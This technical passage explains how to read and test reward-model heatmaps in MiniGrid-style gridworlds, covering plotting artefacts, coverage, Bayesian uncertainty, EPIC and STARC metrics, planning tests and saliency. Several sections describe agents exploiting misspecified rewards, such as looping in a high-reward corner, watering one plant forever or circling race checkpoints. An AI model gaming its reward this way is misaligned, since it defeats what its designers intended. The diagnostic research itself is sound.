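*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) has a small example of the problem. An agent moves up or down through three ordinary states, and entering the goal at the bottom earns 1. With γ = 0, the optimal action value equals the immediate reward, so it is 1 for moving down from the lowest ordinary state and 0 for every other move. The figure leaves out the goal because values there are 0 by definition.

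In the running example, suppose a state-action model gives 1 for entering the goal, −1 for entering lava and 0 for every other step. Only two of the 432 outputs are then 1, one for moving forward while facing down from the cell above the goal and the other for moving forward while facing right from the cell to the goal's left. A map of each cell's maximum output shows those two cells at 1.

Averaging each cell's outputs uniformly nearly erases the peaks next to the goal. The cell above the goal averages 1/12, or 0.083. The cell to the left of the goal has lava on its other side, so its outputs include a 1 and a −1 that cancel, and its average is exactly 0. If each output also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error in an average of twelve has a standard deviation of about 0.087, which is about as large as the remaining peak.

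The reward model also has twelve outputs for the goal cell, but the agent never acts from there, so the model was never trained on the inputs that produce them. The goal cell's colour on such a map therefore comes from generalisation.

### Impossible orientations on the goal

A model that scores states assigns the goal's reward to the goal cell, but only in some orientations. The agent can enter the corner goal facing down or right, and it can't turn afterwards because the episode is over. If the model outputs 1 in those two orientations and 0 in the other two, the average is 0.5.

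The size of this effect depends on the walls around the goal:

| Goal's location | Possible orientations | Average on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 4 | 1 |
| Beside one wall | 3 | 0.75 |
| Corner | 2 | 0.5 |
| End of a corridor | 1 | 0.25 |

Moving the goal from the corner to the middle of a room would double its brightness on the map, even if the model had learned the same thing in both places. Lava has the same problem. If a lava tile scores −1 in each possible orientation and 0 in the others, the two tiles beside the gap average −0.75 and the other three average −0.5, although stepping into any of them is equally bad.

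The network also won't necessarily output 0 for the two impossible orientations. It could just as well output 3 for both, which would make the average 2 and the maximum 3. The remedy is to find the possible states by searching outwards from the start with the environment's step function, and to average only over those. In the running example, the search finds 134 of the 144 states.

The input at the goal is also unusual. In the full-grid encoding, the agent's entry replaces whatever lies under it, so the goal disappears from the input when the agent stands on it. The model that Michaud and colleagues trained gave a high output whenever the input contained no goal, so the goal cell was bright on the map because the goal was missing, rather than because the agent had reached it.

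A goal can even be bright by construction. When Verma and Metcalf forced all the learned rewards to lie between −1 and 0, the goal had a reward of 0, so every other cell was bound to be darker, whatever the network had learned.

### Reward that has no cell

Some training methods store part of the goal's reward off the grid. Reinforcement learning theory often treats the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a method for learning from demonstrations, learns a reward for this state explicitly. Its input has an extra entry that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and all the other entries are 0 in the absorbing state. The return from the final step is then

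$$R_T = r(s_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r(s_{\text{abs}})}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and a learned reward of 0.1 in the absorbing state, the second term is 9.9. If the first term were 0, a map of the grid would show no goal, but the agent would still have a strong incentive to finish. The absorbing state's reward should therefore appear as a number beside the map.

Extending clips past the end of the episode with zero rewards instead fixes this reward at 0. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes people count the time after the end as worth nothing. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward learning, criticises many imitation-learning programs for assigning terminal states a value of zero. The two positions are compatible because Knox and colleagues include the zero in training, where the other rewards can adjust to it, whereas the learned rewards have not adjusted to a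 zero that the code inserts by default.

Two of the *DERAIL* tasks can expose the problem before anyone draws a map. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state and finish early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards finishing early will do well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

### Few comparisons contain the goal

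The goal occupies one cell in 36, so short clips seldom reach it. The way researchers choose clips can make the goal even rarer in the data. In some experiments in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, each clip had a random starting state and three random actions. The researchers replaced any clip that ended before its third step, so the goal could appear only on a clip's last step.

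In the running example, with starts spread evenly over the 30 floor cells and four orientations, 0.5% of clips contain the goal under this rule. Keeping the clips that end early raises the share to about 1.5%. With 64 comparisons, or 128 clips, the chance that no clip contains the goal is 53% under this rule and 15% if the clips that end early are kept.

The same study compared the two rules on 30 gridworlds with noisy simulated raters. Agents that took the action with the highest learned output did significantly better when training included the clips that ended early, at every dataset size except the smallest (300 preferences). Constant shifts don't affect these agents, so the improvement probably came from having more clips that reach the goal.

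A single winning clip raises the predicted reward of all its steps equally, so a peak at the goal takes many clips to form. In the running example, 15 combinations of starting state and actions reach the goal on exactly the third step.

If each of the 15 clips wins once, the step onto the goal from above appears in nine winning clips and the step from the left in six, while no other step appears in more than four. The first training update therefore raises the predicted reward for the step from above a little over twice as much as for the most common step elsewhere. The peak at the goal depends on many different paths ending there.

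### Is the peak missing from the plot or from the model?

A blank goal can come from the plotting code or from the training, and different checks apply to each.

You can test the plot by replacing the learned model with a hand-written function that returns 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise. If the goal's reward doesn't appear where the map's labels place it, the projection or the code is wrong.

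Ranking the model's outputs for the two moves onto the goal among the 360 state-action pairs that start on floor tests whether the model has learned the reward. If the two moves rank first and second, the model has learned it, but the map doesn't show it.

A goal cell may rank low because the model doesn't favour entering it, or because the model has learned an advantage function, in which case the step onto the goal has an output of 0, like every other best action. With a true reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, turning away in front of the goal has an advantage of 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. The output for moving onto the goal should therefore also be compared with the outputs for turning in the same state. If it is clearly higher, the model favours entering the goal over turning away.

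If it isn't, the next thing to check is how many training clips contain the goal and how many of those the raters preferred. The next step is to add pairs of clips that are identical until the last step, when the agent enters the goal in one and turns in the other. The shared steps cancel, so the model's predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two final rewards. If the peak appears after retraining, the original data contained too little about the goal. If the raters choose the clip with the goal and the peak still doesn't appear, the fault may be in the model's input or the training code.

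### Untrained networks already have peaks

In a cell that no clip visited, the output depends on the network's random initial weights and the side effects of training on other cells. Standard initialisation methods draw the weights from an even distribution, but maps by Verma and Kambhampati showed that the resulting rewards have peaks even before training.

These peaks also affect the data, because the agent follows the initial reward when it collects its first clips. Verma and Kambhampati add that many early pairs are then very similar, which makes them tiring to compare.

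One remedy is to train the reward network to output a constant before preference learning begins. The agent first explores for 15 episodes without feedback, and the network then learns to output 0.4 for every state visited. On the 7 by 7 grid, this gave almost every cell an initial reward of 0.4. On the 15 by 15 grid, the initial rewards were less even, but in unseen cells far from the agent's starting cell they were still more consistent than with standard initialisation.

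Agents that started from the constant earned more reward than those that started from standard initialisations, and their results varied less between runs. Starting with all weights at zero gave even less variation but poor performance. Each result is an average of only three runs with an error-free simulated rater, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The remedy makes the initial map flat, but it adds no information about unvisited cells. If training later lowers the predicted reward for visited floor cells to 0.1, an unvisited corner still at 0.4 will look attractive.

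A copy of the network saved before training can provide a baseline map, drawn with the same code, context and colour scale. A third panel can show the trained outputs minus the untrained ones, after removing any constant shift. A peak that existed before training will largely vanish from this panel. If a cell did not change, its colour is probably left over from initialisation. A change in an unvisited cell is harder to interpret, because it may still come from generalisation.

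Every model needs its own baseline. If the network takes coordinates as input, its untrained output may rise steadily in one direction, so the highest value is likely to be in a corner. The goal in a grid task is often in a corner too, so a chance match is more likely than it would be if the highest value were equally likely to be in any cell.

### AVRIL: showing uncertainty beside the reward

A Bayesian method starts with a range of possible rewards for each state, called the prior, and narrows it as evidence arrives. The result, called the posterior, has a mean and a standard deviation. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced AVRIL, which learns such a distribution from demonstrations. One network outputs the mean and variance of the reward, a second learns action values, and a constraint keeps the two consistent. AVRIL's prior has a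 mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Their main interest was medical decisions, where nobody knows the true reward, so they also tested AVRIL on a small grid. They drew four heat maps side by side:

1. the true reward;
2. how often the demonstrator was in each state;
3. the posterior mean;
4. the posterior standard deviation.

The fourth panel looked roughly like the second with its colours reversed. Uncertainty was low where the demonstrator had been and high elsewhere. Readers can therefore see which parts of the posterior mean come from evidence, which they couldn't tell from the third panel alone.

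This good match is partly due to the small scale of the test. On the grid, AVRIL stored the rewards in a table, so learning about one state had no direct effect on the entries for others. With a neural network, all states share the same weights. AVRIL's practical training objective applies the pull towards the prior only at the demonstrated steps, so it doesn't ensure that uncertainty is high elsewhere. In an unvisited state, both the mean and the variance of the reward are generalised from the demonstrated steps.

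Low uncertainty along the demonstrator's path can also be misleading, because many rewards fit the same demonstration. A narrow posterior there depends partly on the prior and on an assumption about how good the demonstrator is.

### MAVRL: four types of feedback, four patterns

Baur and colleagues extended AVRIL to comparisons, ratings and stops. They drew maps for three 10 by 10 worlds, one with a sparse reward, one with a cliff and one with traps. Each world has separate panels for 2 demonstrations, 256 comparisons and 128 ratings, and a panel for all feedback types combined. The captions list no separate panel for stops and give no number of stops for the combined panel.

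These budgets differ from those in the paper's main grid experiments, which used 1 demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. The maps for comparisons show models trained with four times as much feedback as the models in the main experiments. The maps are therefore not a sound basis for explaining the returns or EPIC distances that the paper reports.

The reward in these worlds depends only on the state, and there are no orientations to combine. In the version with coloured squares, each square's size is |1 − variance|. Since the prior has a variance of 1, a cell without any evidence should have no square, and a cell with no remaining uncertainty should have a full one. But because of the absolute value, a variance of 1.5 gives the same size as 0.5, and a variance of 2 gives a full square. If a network's variance can exceed 1, cells with very high uncertainty could look certain.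 The paper also has a version that avoids this by showing the mean and variance in separate panels.

All the feedback came from simulated people. The table summarises how each type worked and what Baur and colleagues found in the maps.

| Feedback | Simulated behaviour | Pattern in the reward map |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Chooses actions with probabilities that rise steeply with their true value | Low uncertainty along the route, large areas undetermined |
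| Comparisons | Chooses between two 10-step clips of random behaviour | Broad coverage, but sometimes high reward on often-visited intermediate cells |
| Ratings | Gives a 10-step clip one of five grades | Goal reliably visible, little detail around it |
| Stops | Interrupts a clip as mistakes accumulate | Bad areas clear, little guidance about where to go |

The comparison formula helps to explain the bright intermediate cells. Suppose the model stores one reward per cell, and a rater prefers the first of two clips of length L. If n¹(c) and n²(c) are the numbers of steps the two clips spend in cell c, and P is the model's probability for the rater's choice, then training pushes the reward in that cell by an amount proportional to

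$$\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial \hat r(c)} = \frac{\beta}{L}\left(n^1(c)-n^2(c)\right)(1-P)$$

With β = 5, L = 10 and P = 0.5 at the start of training, a cell gets a push of 0.25 for each extra step the winning clip spends there compared with the losing clip. If the winning clip spends four steps in an intermediate cell and one at the goal, and the losing clip visits neither, the intermediate cell gets a push of 1 and the goal only 0.25. Until later comparisons correct this, the map will be brightest at the intermediate cell just because the agent spent more time there.

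Ratings may be more reliable than comparisons for locating the goal because all clips are graded on the same scale, so a clip that reaches the goal can get a top grade on its own. In a comparison, how informative that clip is depends on the clip it is paired with. Comparing two clips that both reach the goal gives little information about how much better the goal is than the floor.

For stops, the simulated person keeps a running total of regret, which shrinks to a tenth at every step before the newest regret is added:

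$$\mathcal{R}_t = 0.1\,\mathcal{R}_{t-1} + \Delta_t \qquad h_t = 1-e^{-\lambda \mathcal{R}_t}$$

Here Δ is the regret of the current action and h is the probability of stopping the agent at that step. A mistake from two steps ago counts for 1% of its original size, so a stop usually indicates a problem with something the agent has just done. The researchers set λ so that the highest total in a typical clip gives a 63% chance of a stop. Stops make bad areas easy to locate, but they don't show which action would have been better.

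Combining the feedback types reduced these weaknesses, and Baur and colleagues report that the combined model reconstructed the true reward with high fidelity. The descriptions of the individual patterns come from inspecting maps, not from measurement, and real people may give feedback with biases that the simulation lacks. The patterns are still useful as warnings that bright cells along common routes are suspect in a map learned from comparisons, and that most of the area away from the demonstrations is best ignored in a map learned from demonstrations.

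### Small artefacts can trap an agent

An error can be too small to notice on a map and still change what an agent learns. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) trained reward models for simulated houses divided into grids. The agent has a position and one of four orientations, as in MiniGrid, and can step forward, turn left, turn right or interact with an object. The reward model receives a command such as "go to the fruit bowl" and images of the view in all four directions. It adds up its encodings of the four images, so turning on the spot doesn't change the visual part of its input.

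The researchers compared rewards learned from ten demonstrations per task with rewards fitted directly to the true values. The maps of the rewards from demonstrations tended to be noisy and contain small artefacts. The researchers then measured how often agents completed the training tasks. Some agents planned exactly with full knowledge of the house, and others used DQN, an algorithm that learns by trial and error.

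| Success on training tasks | Exact planning | DQN with shaping | DQN without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from demonstrations | 66.9% | 12.9% | 8.0% |
| Reward fitted to true values | 86.1% | 54.7% | 7.5% |

The potential for the shaping was the optimal value function, which leads the agent towards the goal.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a planner can ignore small variations because it accounts for the large reward at the goal. An agent that learns by trial and error may never find that reward, in which case the small variations determine what it does.

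The running example shows how small these artefacts can be. Fu and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for completing a task and used γ = 0.99, so the fastest route is worth 10 × 0.99¹² = 8.86. Suppose the model outputs 0.05 instead of 0 in one floor cell near the start. Staying there forever is worth at most 5, so an exact planner still goes to the goal. It would stay only if the output were above about 0.089. But an agent that has never reached the goal compares 5 with 0 and learns to stay. On a colour scale from 0 to 10, an error of 0.05 is half a percent of the range and would be practically invisible.

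The results only partly fit this explanation. Without shaping, agents failed just as often with the reward fitted to true values, so artefacts can't have been the main problem there. The agents hardly ever found any reward. With shaping, the gap between the two rewards is large, as the explanation predicts. But the exact planner also did worse with the reward from demonstrations, so that reward must have contained more serious errors as well.

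One of those errors was that, in tasks such as moving a pan to the living room, the learned model often rewarded the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down. A map for an agent holding the pan would be bright in the right place, so a person has to compare that map with the model's output after the agent puts the pan down there to find the error.

### Visit counts and masks

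A panel of visit counts beside the map is useful only if the counts match the model's inputs. The counter in Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* records each action with the agent's position and direction after the step. When the agent enters the goal, the counter adds a visit to the goal cell, but a state-action model receives the neighbouring cell as its input. A coverage map from this counter would therefore mark the goal cell as visited even if the model had never been trained on it. For such a model, the code should save the position and direction before each step.

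Counts per cell can also hide missing orientations. An agent facing a wall stays in the same state whenever it tries to move forward, but it can have its back to a wall only after turning or starting in that cell. Random behaviour therefore produces more data with the agent facing a wall than with its back to one. A panel for each orientation, or a map of the lowest of the four counts in each cell, would show the difference.

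When a reward model is trained on comparisons, its reward for a frequently visited cell can still be unreliable. If every clip starts in the same cell and leaves it on the first step, that cell has one visit per clip, but the visits cancel in every pair. A better measure than the visit count is the sum of |n¹(c) − n²(c)| over all the comparisons, where n¹(c) and n²(c) are the two clips' visits to cell c. This sum is 0 for the starting cell, whose reward the comparisons don't determine.

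A mask goes further and hides the cells with too little data. This stops readers from interpreting noise, which helps when the map illustrates what the feedback taught the model, but it is dangerous when the map is part of a safety check. If the model outputs 9 for a rarely visited corner and 1 for the goal, the masked map looks correct, but an agent trained on the model can still collect the 9. Hatching marks the same cells as unreliable and leaves their colours visible, and a list of the highest outputs in the hatched cells shows where a new agent might go.

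### Spread between models and posterior variance

Visit counts don't account for generalisation. A model may be accurate in an unvisited floor cell because it looks like hundreds of visited ones. An ensemble, meaning several models retrained from different random seeds, can help identify such cells. The map shows the standard deviation of the models' rescaled outputs in each cell. With only five models, that standard deviation is uncertain by about a third.

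Agreement between the models is weak evidence that they are right, because they have the same data, architecture and raters and so can make the same mistake. Verma and Kambhampati's initialisation would make this worse. If every model starts at 0.4 everywhere, they may all still output about 0.4 in an unvisited corner, and the spread would be close to zero even though the models have no training data from there.

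The posterior variance from a Bayesian model is cheaper, because it needs only one model, but it depends on assumptions about the feedback. Consider a single cell with a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and n direct ratings of its reward with an assumed noise variance of v. The posterior variance is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{1+n/v}$$

The ratings themselves don't appear in this formula, so with 20 ratings and v = 1, the standard deviation is 0.22 whatever the raters answered. If the raters all share a bias that raises their ratings by 2, the posterior mean is about 1.9 too high, almost nine standard deviations from the truth. Adding more ratings with the same bias would shrink the standard deviation without making the mean more accurate.

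Baur and colleagues tested wrong assumptions of this kind. In one test, the model assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator when the actual one was nearly random, and agents trained on all four feedback types scored 38 instead of 100 in the cliff world. The test didn't measure whether the variance rose, but the formula shows why the variance can't be relied on as a warning.

### Asking about the doubtful cells

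Counts, masks and spread only identify missing information, which new feedback can supply. Chan and van der Schaar note that uncertainty could guide further data collection, which Baur and colleagues leave for future work.

An easy first step is to start episodes in more places. Farama Foundation's *Empty*, a MiniGrid task in a bare room, has variants that randomize the starting position in each episode. Random starts spread visits across more cells, but most of the new clips will still show ordinary floor.

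Targeted queries use the raters' time better. The most urgent cells to query have a high output and either little data or a large spread, because an agent trained on the model is likely to go there. Cells with very low outputs come next, since a false penalty could keep the agent off the only good route. To test a suspicious corner, a person can build two clips of equal length that start and end in the same state, only one of which passes through the corner. If raters have no preference but the model scores the clip through the corner much higher, the model is wrong there.

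These pairs should then go into the training data, and the map has to be redrawn once the model is retrained. Lowering one false peak can leave another rarely visited cell with the highest output, and that cell is the next one to ask about.

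## Which further tests show whether the model captures the intended preferences?

A person who knows where the goal is will see some support for the model in almost any map with a bright patch near the goal. Better tests start from predictions that could turn out wrong, about both the model's outputs and the behaviour they lead to, on the original grid and on changed ones.

### Scoring the map against written predictions

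The predictions have to exist before anyone sees the map. For a state-action model in the running example, the intended preferences give a short list. In each of the 12 states where the agent faces lava, moving forward should have a lower output than turning left. In the two states where it faces the goal, moving forward should have a higher output than turning left. If $x_i$ is the input that should score higher in pair i and $y_i$ is the one that should score lower, the score over m pairs is

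$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat r(x_i) > \hat r(y_i)\right]$$

Random outputs would get about half the pairs right. A perfect score is weaker evidence than 14 independent correct answers would be, because 12 of the pairs test the same fact, and a network that recognises lava will probably get all 12 right. Scoring the untrained network on the same pairs gives a baseline.

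A model that has learned action values instead of rewards would also satisfy the listed predictions, since stepping into lava has a lower action value than turning, and reaching the goal has a higher one than delaying. The predictions also don't cover ordinary floor, so a model that gives its highest output to a remote corner could satisfy them all. Adding the prediction that the highest value on the whole map is at the goal would rule out such a model.

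Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) tested this prediction in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model is a network that generates data by starting from noise and removing it step by step. In this study, the data were whole trajectories of a ball in a maze. The researchers trained one model on trajectories between random points and another on trajectories to a single fixed goal, then trained a reward network to account for the difference between the two models. They had 160 learned rewards to check, from four mazes, eight goals per maze and five random seeds per goal.

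Each cell on a map shows the average reward of the stretches of trajectory that passed through it. A run counted as a success if the map's highest point lay within one cell of the true goal. Of the 160 runs, 125 succeeded (78.12%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 6.40 points). About one run in five failed, which readers could not have learned from a few attractive example maps.

Two choices make the result look slightly better or more certain than it is. Nuti and colleagues smoothed the maps a little to remove artefacts before looking for the peak, but smoothing can also remove isolated false peaks that could trap an agent. They also calculated their interval as if the 160 runs were independent, although every five runs share the same maze and goal.

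The one-cell margin matters more on a small grid. In the running example, 4 of the 36 cells are within one cell of the goal, counting diagonals, so a randomly placed peak would pass 11% of the time. If the goal were in the middle of the room, that would rise to 25%.

Nuti and colleagues also tested whether a simple classifier could tell goal-directed trajectories from undirected ones using only the learned reward. Its accuracy averaged 84% but ranged from 65% to 97% between goals. Guessing would give 50%, so for some goals the reward carried little information about whether a trajectory was directed at the goal.

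### Similarity scores and matching actions

When the true reward is known, as it is in a toy world, a score can cover every cell instead of a list of pairs. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) recovered a reward function on a 16 by 16 grid from the complete optimal policy. They set up the problem so that a standard solver finds the best solution instead of getting stuck at a merely good one. They measured the match with cosine similarity:

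$$\cos(r,\hat r) = \frac{\sum_c r(c)\,\hat r(c)}{\sqrt{\sum_c r(c)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c \hat r(c)^2}}$$

The cosine similarity was 0.85, and a random reward would reportedly score around 0. That baseline depends on where the reward scale's zero point is set. Suppose the true map of the running example has lava at 0, floor at 0.5 and the goal at 1, as it would after min-max scaling. A map with 0.5 in every cell then has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the true map, although it contains no information. Subtracting each map's mean before the calculation turns the score into a correlation, which does not change when a constant is added to every cell of a map.

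Zhu and colleagues also compared the best action under the recovered reward with the best action under the true one. The two matched in 94% of states, so they differed in about 15 of 256. The effect of those differences depends on where they occur. In the running example, every route from the left side to the goal goes through one state, in which the agent stands just left of the gap and faces it. If the policy turns left in that state but is correct everywhere else, it turns right in the next state, returns to the first, and repeats this forever. This policy chooses the best action in 119 of the 120 floor states, or 99%, but never reaches the goal from any of the 72 states on the left side.

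### EPIC distance, step by step

Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't affect its correlation with the intended reward, but potential shaping can, so a harmlessly shaped reward would still get a poor score. EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the shaping before computing the correlation.

The first step replaces each reward with a canonical version:

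$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\right]$$

The capital letters stand for random states and actions, drawn independently from distributions the user chooses. The second term estimates how rewarding it is to act from the state the agent enters, and the third does the same for the state it leaves. Adding a shaping term to r changes the four terms by amounts that sum to zero, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same canonical form.

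The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The third step turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

A grid with two cells is enough to show how this works. The agent can stay in its cell or move to the other one, and it gets a reward of 1 whenever it ends a step in the second cell. The shaped version of this reward uses potentials of 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9, and all draws are uniform.

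| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in first cell | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| First to second | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Second to first | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Stay in second cell | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The raw columns have a correlation of 0.89, which would give a distance of 0.24. The canonical forms are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0.

The choice of distribution can greatly change the EPIC distance. In the running example, let the true reward be 1 for a step that ends on the goal, −1 for one that ends on lava and 0 for one that ends on floor. Suppose the model is correct except that it gives lava 0. Both rewards depend only on the cell where the step ends, so EPIC's first step just subtracts a constant from each. If a step is equally likely to end on any of the 36 cells, the distance is 0.51. If the transitions come from the fastest route to the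 goal, the distance is 0, because that route never enters lava. An EPIC distance is therefore hard to interpret unless the distribution is reported with it.

A bigger limitation is that EPIC needs a true reward to compare with. Michaud and colleagues point out that people use reward learning when nobody can write that reward down. EPIC is therefore useful for testing a training method in toy worlds, but it can't check a model trained on real feedback. EPIC can also measure the distance between two models trained on different raters' feedback, but a small distance shows only that the models agree.

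### What later metrics correct

EPIC's first step draws states and actions independently, so on a grid it mostly queries the model on impossible transitions, where the model's outputs mean little. Wulfe and colleagues proposed a metric that uses the environment's dynamics to keep the queries close to transitions that can happen.

STARC, a family of metrics that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2023, also corrects EPIC's treatment of chance. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Paying 1 in both cases or 2 in only one of them gives every policy the same expected return, but EPIC still reports a difference. One version of STARC avoids this by averaging over the possible next states:

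$$c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right] - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and $V^{\pi}$ is its value function under the given reward. The metric then divides each canonical reward by its size to remove differences in scale, and measures the distance between the results.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on how much true return an agent could lose, in the worst case, by following the wrong reward. Each action in MiniGrid normally has one result, so the way the distance handles chance makes no difference there, but excluding impossible transitions still matters. Computing the distance requires the environment's dynamics, which MiniGrid supplies, and still requires a true reward.

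### Planning on the learned reward

A more direct test is to compute the best policy under the learned reward and look at what it does. On a small grid, value iteration can do this exactly. It starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly applies

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\left[\hat r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

where s′ is the state the action leads to, and V stays at 0 once the episode is over. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, 88 rounds bring every value in the running example within 0.001 of the exact one. That takes about 32,000 small calculations, which a laptop finishes in a moment. The policy then picks the action with the highest bracketed value in each state.

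The next test is to simulate this policy from all 120 floor states and count how often it reaches the goal, enters lava or does neither. An agent that has done neither after 120 steps must have visited some state twice, so it will repeat the same loop forever.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) define a misspecified reward by this kind of test. If J is the expected return under the true reward r, the learned reward is misspecified when

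$$J(\pi^*_{\hat r}) < J(\pi^*_{r})$$

that is, when its best policy earns less true reward than the truly best policy.

Planning can lead to the opposite conclusion from EPIC. The table compares the model that gives lava a reward of 0 with one that makes a different mistake, giving 0.5 instead of 0 for steps that end in the bottom left corner. All cells are again equally likely.

| Error in the model | EPIC distance | Best policy from the start |
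|---|---|---|
| Lava scores 0 instead of −1 | 0.51 | Takes the fastest route to the goal |
| One corner scores 0.5 instead of 0 | 0.10 | Walks to the corner and stays there |

The missing lava penalty does no harm because lava still ends the episode without a reward, so a discounting agent has no reason to enter it. The corner gives a reward of 0.5 on every step, which adds up to 5, while the goal gives a single reward of 1. Planning shows that the agent prefers the corner from all 120 floor states, including the two directly in front of the goal.

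Baur and colleagues report a less extreme mismatch. They trained agents on the learned rewards and scored them on a scale where 100 is close to optimal and 0 is random behaviour. In the world with a sparse reward, the combination of feedback types with the lowest EPIC distance, 0.380, led to a score of 82.3. Using all four types together gave a distance of 0.383 and a score of 100.

The two rewards were effectively equally close to the true one by EPIC's measure, yet their agents differed by almost 18 points. The gap of 0.003 between their distances is too small to show that the better reward produced the worse agent, because individual distances had margins of error of about 0.02 to 0.07 in a separate experiment in the same world.

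That separate experiment gave every combination of feedback types the same total of 64 pieces of feedback. In the cliff world, the lowest distance (0.591) came with the highest score (99.1), but the second-lowest distance (0.604) came with a score of only 64.9. A distance of 0.591 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30, so the top-scoring agents did almost perfectly with a reward that bore little overall resemblance to the true one.

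Nuti and colleagues also trained new agents on their learned rewards. These agents earned 74% as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward, with about 80% in the two simpler mazes and 67% in the two harder ones. The peak test did not reveal this difference, since the peak was near the goal about equally often in the simpler and harder mazes (79% and 78%). However, the margins of error are wide, and some of the drop may come from how agents learn in larger mazes.

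Without a true reward, people have to judge the trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use these judgments to repair hand-written rewards. They train a policy on the current reward, pair its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an older or hand-coded one, and ask people which trajectory in each pair is better. When people reject a trajectory that the reward had ranked higher, the method gives priority to lowering the reward on that trajectory's steps over raising it on the other's. On their benchmarks, this needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The same loop should suit a learned reward model, because the policy visits the places where an error would do the most damage.

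### Preferences that depend on what has already happened

A reward model can lead to the wrong behaviour even when its map agrees with the intended preferences in every cell. Suppose an agent has to keep four tomato plants watered, and it waters a plant by standing on its cell. The reward model outputs 1 whenever a step ends on a plant and 0 otherwise. Its map has one bright cell on each plant, and most people would accept it.

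With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays on one plant collects a reward of 1 on every step, for a return of 10. An agent that reaches a new plant every third step gets 3.69. The best policy therefore waters one plant forever while the others dry out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a similar failure in a racing task, where an agent learns to loop through the checkpoints for points and never finishes the race.

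People want the agent in the garden to water dry plants, and whether a plant is dry depends on where the agent has been. A single map gives each cell one colour, so it can't show that the first visit to a plant is worth 1 and the second nothing. If the model's input includes a marker for each dry plant, the markers are part of the context, and 16 maps, one for each combination of markers, would show the preference completely. This approach doesn't scale to preferences such as never entering the same cell twice, which would need a map for every possible set of visited cells, or about a billion maps for the 30 floor cells of the running example.

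A simple test is to create two situations with the same position and orientation but different histories, and compare the model's inputs, then its outputs. If the inputs are identical, the outputs must be too, and no amount of feedback could teach this model the preference. If the inputs differ but the outputs do not, the model could represent the preference but has not learned it.

Planning exposes the garden problem if a person watches the trajectories. Counting the steps the agent spends on plants would not reveal it, because the count would look excellent.

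### Finding out what the output depends on

A model can also give correct outputs for the wrong reason. For example, Michaud and colleagues trained a model that rewarded the absence of a visible goal. They found that rule in two stages, starting with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

Their model took two 11 by 11 greyscale images as input, one from before a step and one from after it. For each pixel i, they calculated the size of the gradient

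$$\left|\frac{\partial \hat r(s,s')}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

which measures how much the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. The gradients were large in the second image and small in the first. This surprised the researchers because an agent that has reached the goal covers it, so only the first image shows where the goal was. A model that followed the true rule would have to use both images.

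They therefore guessed that the model was detecting whether any goal was visible in the second image, and tested this with handmade inputs. Besides the tests with no goal and with two goals, they tried a world with many goals. The true reward for reaching one of them is 1, but the model output a large negative number. So it appears to subtract something for every visible goal, which is a more specific rule than their first guess.

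The same approach worked on Atari games, where Michaud and colleagues blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. In *Seaquest*, the most important region was usually the score display. The score goes up at the moment the player earns a point, so the model could predict the reward without learning how the game works. When the researchers removed the score, the predictions became much noisier. In *Breakout*, the score changes one step too late to be useful, and the model relied mainly on the ball.

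Saliency maps and hand-made inputs don't show whether a strange rule learned by the reward model will change an agent's behaviour. An agent trained on the noisy *Seaquest* reward did about as well as one might hope with a good reward, so a suspicious saliency map is a reason to test the reward by planning with it rather than to reject it.

In MiniGrid, gradients are less suitable, because the input describes objects with whole-number codes. A goal has the code 8 and lava has the code 9, and nothing corresponds to 8.1. It makes more sense to replace one whole tile at a time:

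$$\Delta(c) = \hat r(x) - \hat r(x \text{ with tile } c \text{ replaced by floor})$$

When the agent faces a lava tile, the reward model's output for moving forward should depend mostly on that tile. If replacing a tile on the far side of the room changes the output more than replacing the lava tile does, the model is using something irrelevant.

Hand-made inputs can then test specific suspicions about a state-action model:

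| Change to the input | Expected output for moving forward | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
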